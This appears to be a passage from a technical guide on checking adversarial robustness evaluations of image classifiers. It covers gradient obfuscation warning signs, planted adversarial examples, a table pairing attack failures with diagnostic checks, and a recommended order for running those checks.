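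### More steps, larger budgets and attacks without gradients

Other checks don't depend on knowing the cause. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack beats an iterative one.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one.
- An attack without a budget sometimes fails.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

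In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write that doubling the number of steps should not find more adversarial examples, and they recommend trying at least ten random starts. An attack with a zero gradient passes the doubling test because the extra steps don't change the input. Restarts then do little more than sample random points.

An attack that uses no gradients should do worse than one that does, and Carlini and colleagues advise comparing the two image by image. If only the gradient-free attack breaks an image, the gradient attack missed an adversarial example. If the gradient-free attack breaks nothing new, that is weaker evidence of robustness, because such attacks tend to fail on randomized models and can need more than 100,000 queries, while the Square Attack in AutoAttack stops at 5,000. Adversarial examples transferred from another network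 can also be used to check the gradient attack. They reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained thermometer network to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%.

Accuracy has a known upper limit when the perturbation budget is large enough. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image grey, so a ten-class model cannot score above 10% on a balanced test set if the evaluation is correct. Sabre's original evaluation gave about 93% at that budget.

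Less extreme failures are harder to interpret. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD with no limit on perturbation size on six published robust models, using ten images each. It failed on all ten images for one model and on two to five for the others, and they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. That conclusion seems too strong, because an attack that gets stuck far from the original image hasn't necessarily failed within the usual budget, and even large combinations of attacks improve little on AutoAttack for most such models. The model trained with MMA had the fewest failures, although, as noted earlier, untargeted attacks greatly overestimate the robustness of MMA networks.

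Passing the checks for gradient obfuscation doesn't prove that the gradients are sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) studies a defence that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the five warning signs. On 100 ImageNet classes with a budget of 4/255, one version raised accuracy under PGD from 50.94% to 60.60%. When the attack averaged 25 gradients per step, accuracy fell to 44.50%, lower than without the defence.

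Carlini and colleagues call their checklist neither necessary nor sufficient. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, which re-evaluated thirteen defences in 2020, therefore started with a search of each paper and its code for reasons the defence might fail.

### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test the attack instead of the model. For each image, they keep every layer of the network except the last and train a new two-class final layer to separate slightly perturbed copies of the image from one or more copies at the edge of the perturbation budget. This guarantees that an adversarial example exists, so an attack that finds none is too weak. The test requires a 95% success rate, and the original attacks on 11 of 13 published defences failed it.

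One attack found the planted examples only 4% of the time. The evaluation code had let the network's normalisation statistics change during the attack. Fixing this and increasing the steps from 20 to 75 cut the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

The test is limited for comparing losses because it uses only two classes. With two classes, cross-entropy and the margin loss give the same sign steps unless numbers underflow, so the test cannot show whether an attack targets the wrong class. It can still detect underflow, because Zimmermann and colleagues match the range of the new logits to that of the old ones.

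An attack that used the model's predicted label instead of the true one also passed the test, even though it corrected some of the model's mistakes. The test missed this fault because the modified network makes no mistakes on clean images. A KL attack, which also uses the model's prediction in place of the true label, could pass for the same reason.

### Matching failures to checks

| Failure | Check that exposes it | Can another loss repair it? |
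|---|---|---|
| Complete underflow | Zero entries in the input gradient | Yes, the margin, DLR or rescaled cross-entropy |
| Underflow of the true-class term only | Logit gaps above 17, or a lower result in 64 bits | Yes, the same losses |
| Imbalance between margin terms | Attacks on one logit at a time or on each wrong class | Yes, but replacing cross-entropy with the plain margin barely helps |
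| Zero start of KL | Zero gradient at the clean image | Yes, for the first step; random noise also works |
| KL attack on the wrong side | KL rises while the margin loss falls | Yes, cross-entropy or the margin |
| Non-differentiable component | Zero gradient under every loss, or a stronger transfer or gradient-free attack | No, it needs BPDA or a similar approximation |
| Random component | Different gradients on the same image, or a lower result after averaging | No, it needs averaged gradients |

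### An order for the checks

Pintor and colleagues check the gradient before running the full attack, and leave the attack without a budget until last. Extending their order to the choice of loss gives the following sequence:

1. Inspect the logits on about ten images and compute each input gradient twice, with both cross-entropy and the margin. This takes seconds, and a zero or random gradient would make a full attack pointless. If only cross-entropy gives zeros, the loss is at fault.
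2. Repair any non-differentiable or random component. Until the Jacobian is usable, comparing losses says little about which is better.
3. Run PGD with both losses, recording the margin and the gradient size and keeping the best image from each run. The record separates an attack that converged from one that never moved. Keeping the best image matters because Pintor and colleagues found that PGD in four popular attack libraries returned the last one.
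4. Double the steps and add restarts. This comes after the gradient check because an attack that cannot move would also pass.
5. Rescale the logits, then attack each wrong class separately. Rescaling costs only one more run per divisor, while separate targets can find errors that both untargeted losses miss.
6. Run a gradient-free attack and transfer examples from a similar network. These take longer, but they don't rely on the model's own gradient and so can expose faults that every earlier attack shares.
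7. Enlarge the budget until accuracy should reach zero, and try the attack on planted examples. A failure here shows that the attack can miss adversarial examples but seldom shows why, so it is most useful once the evaluator has ruled out the causes that are easier to identify.
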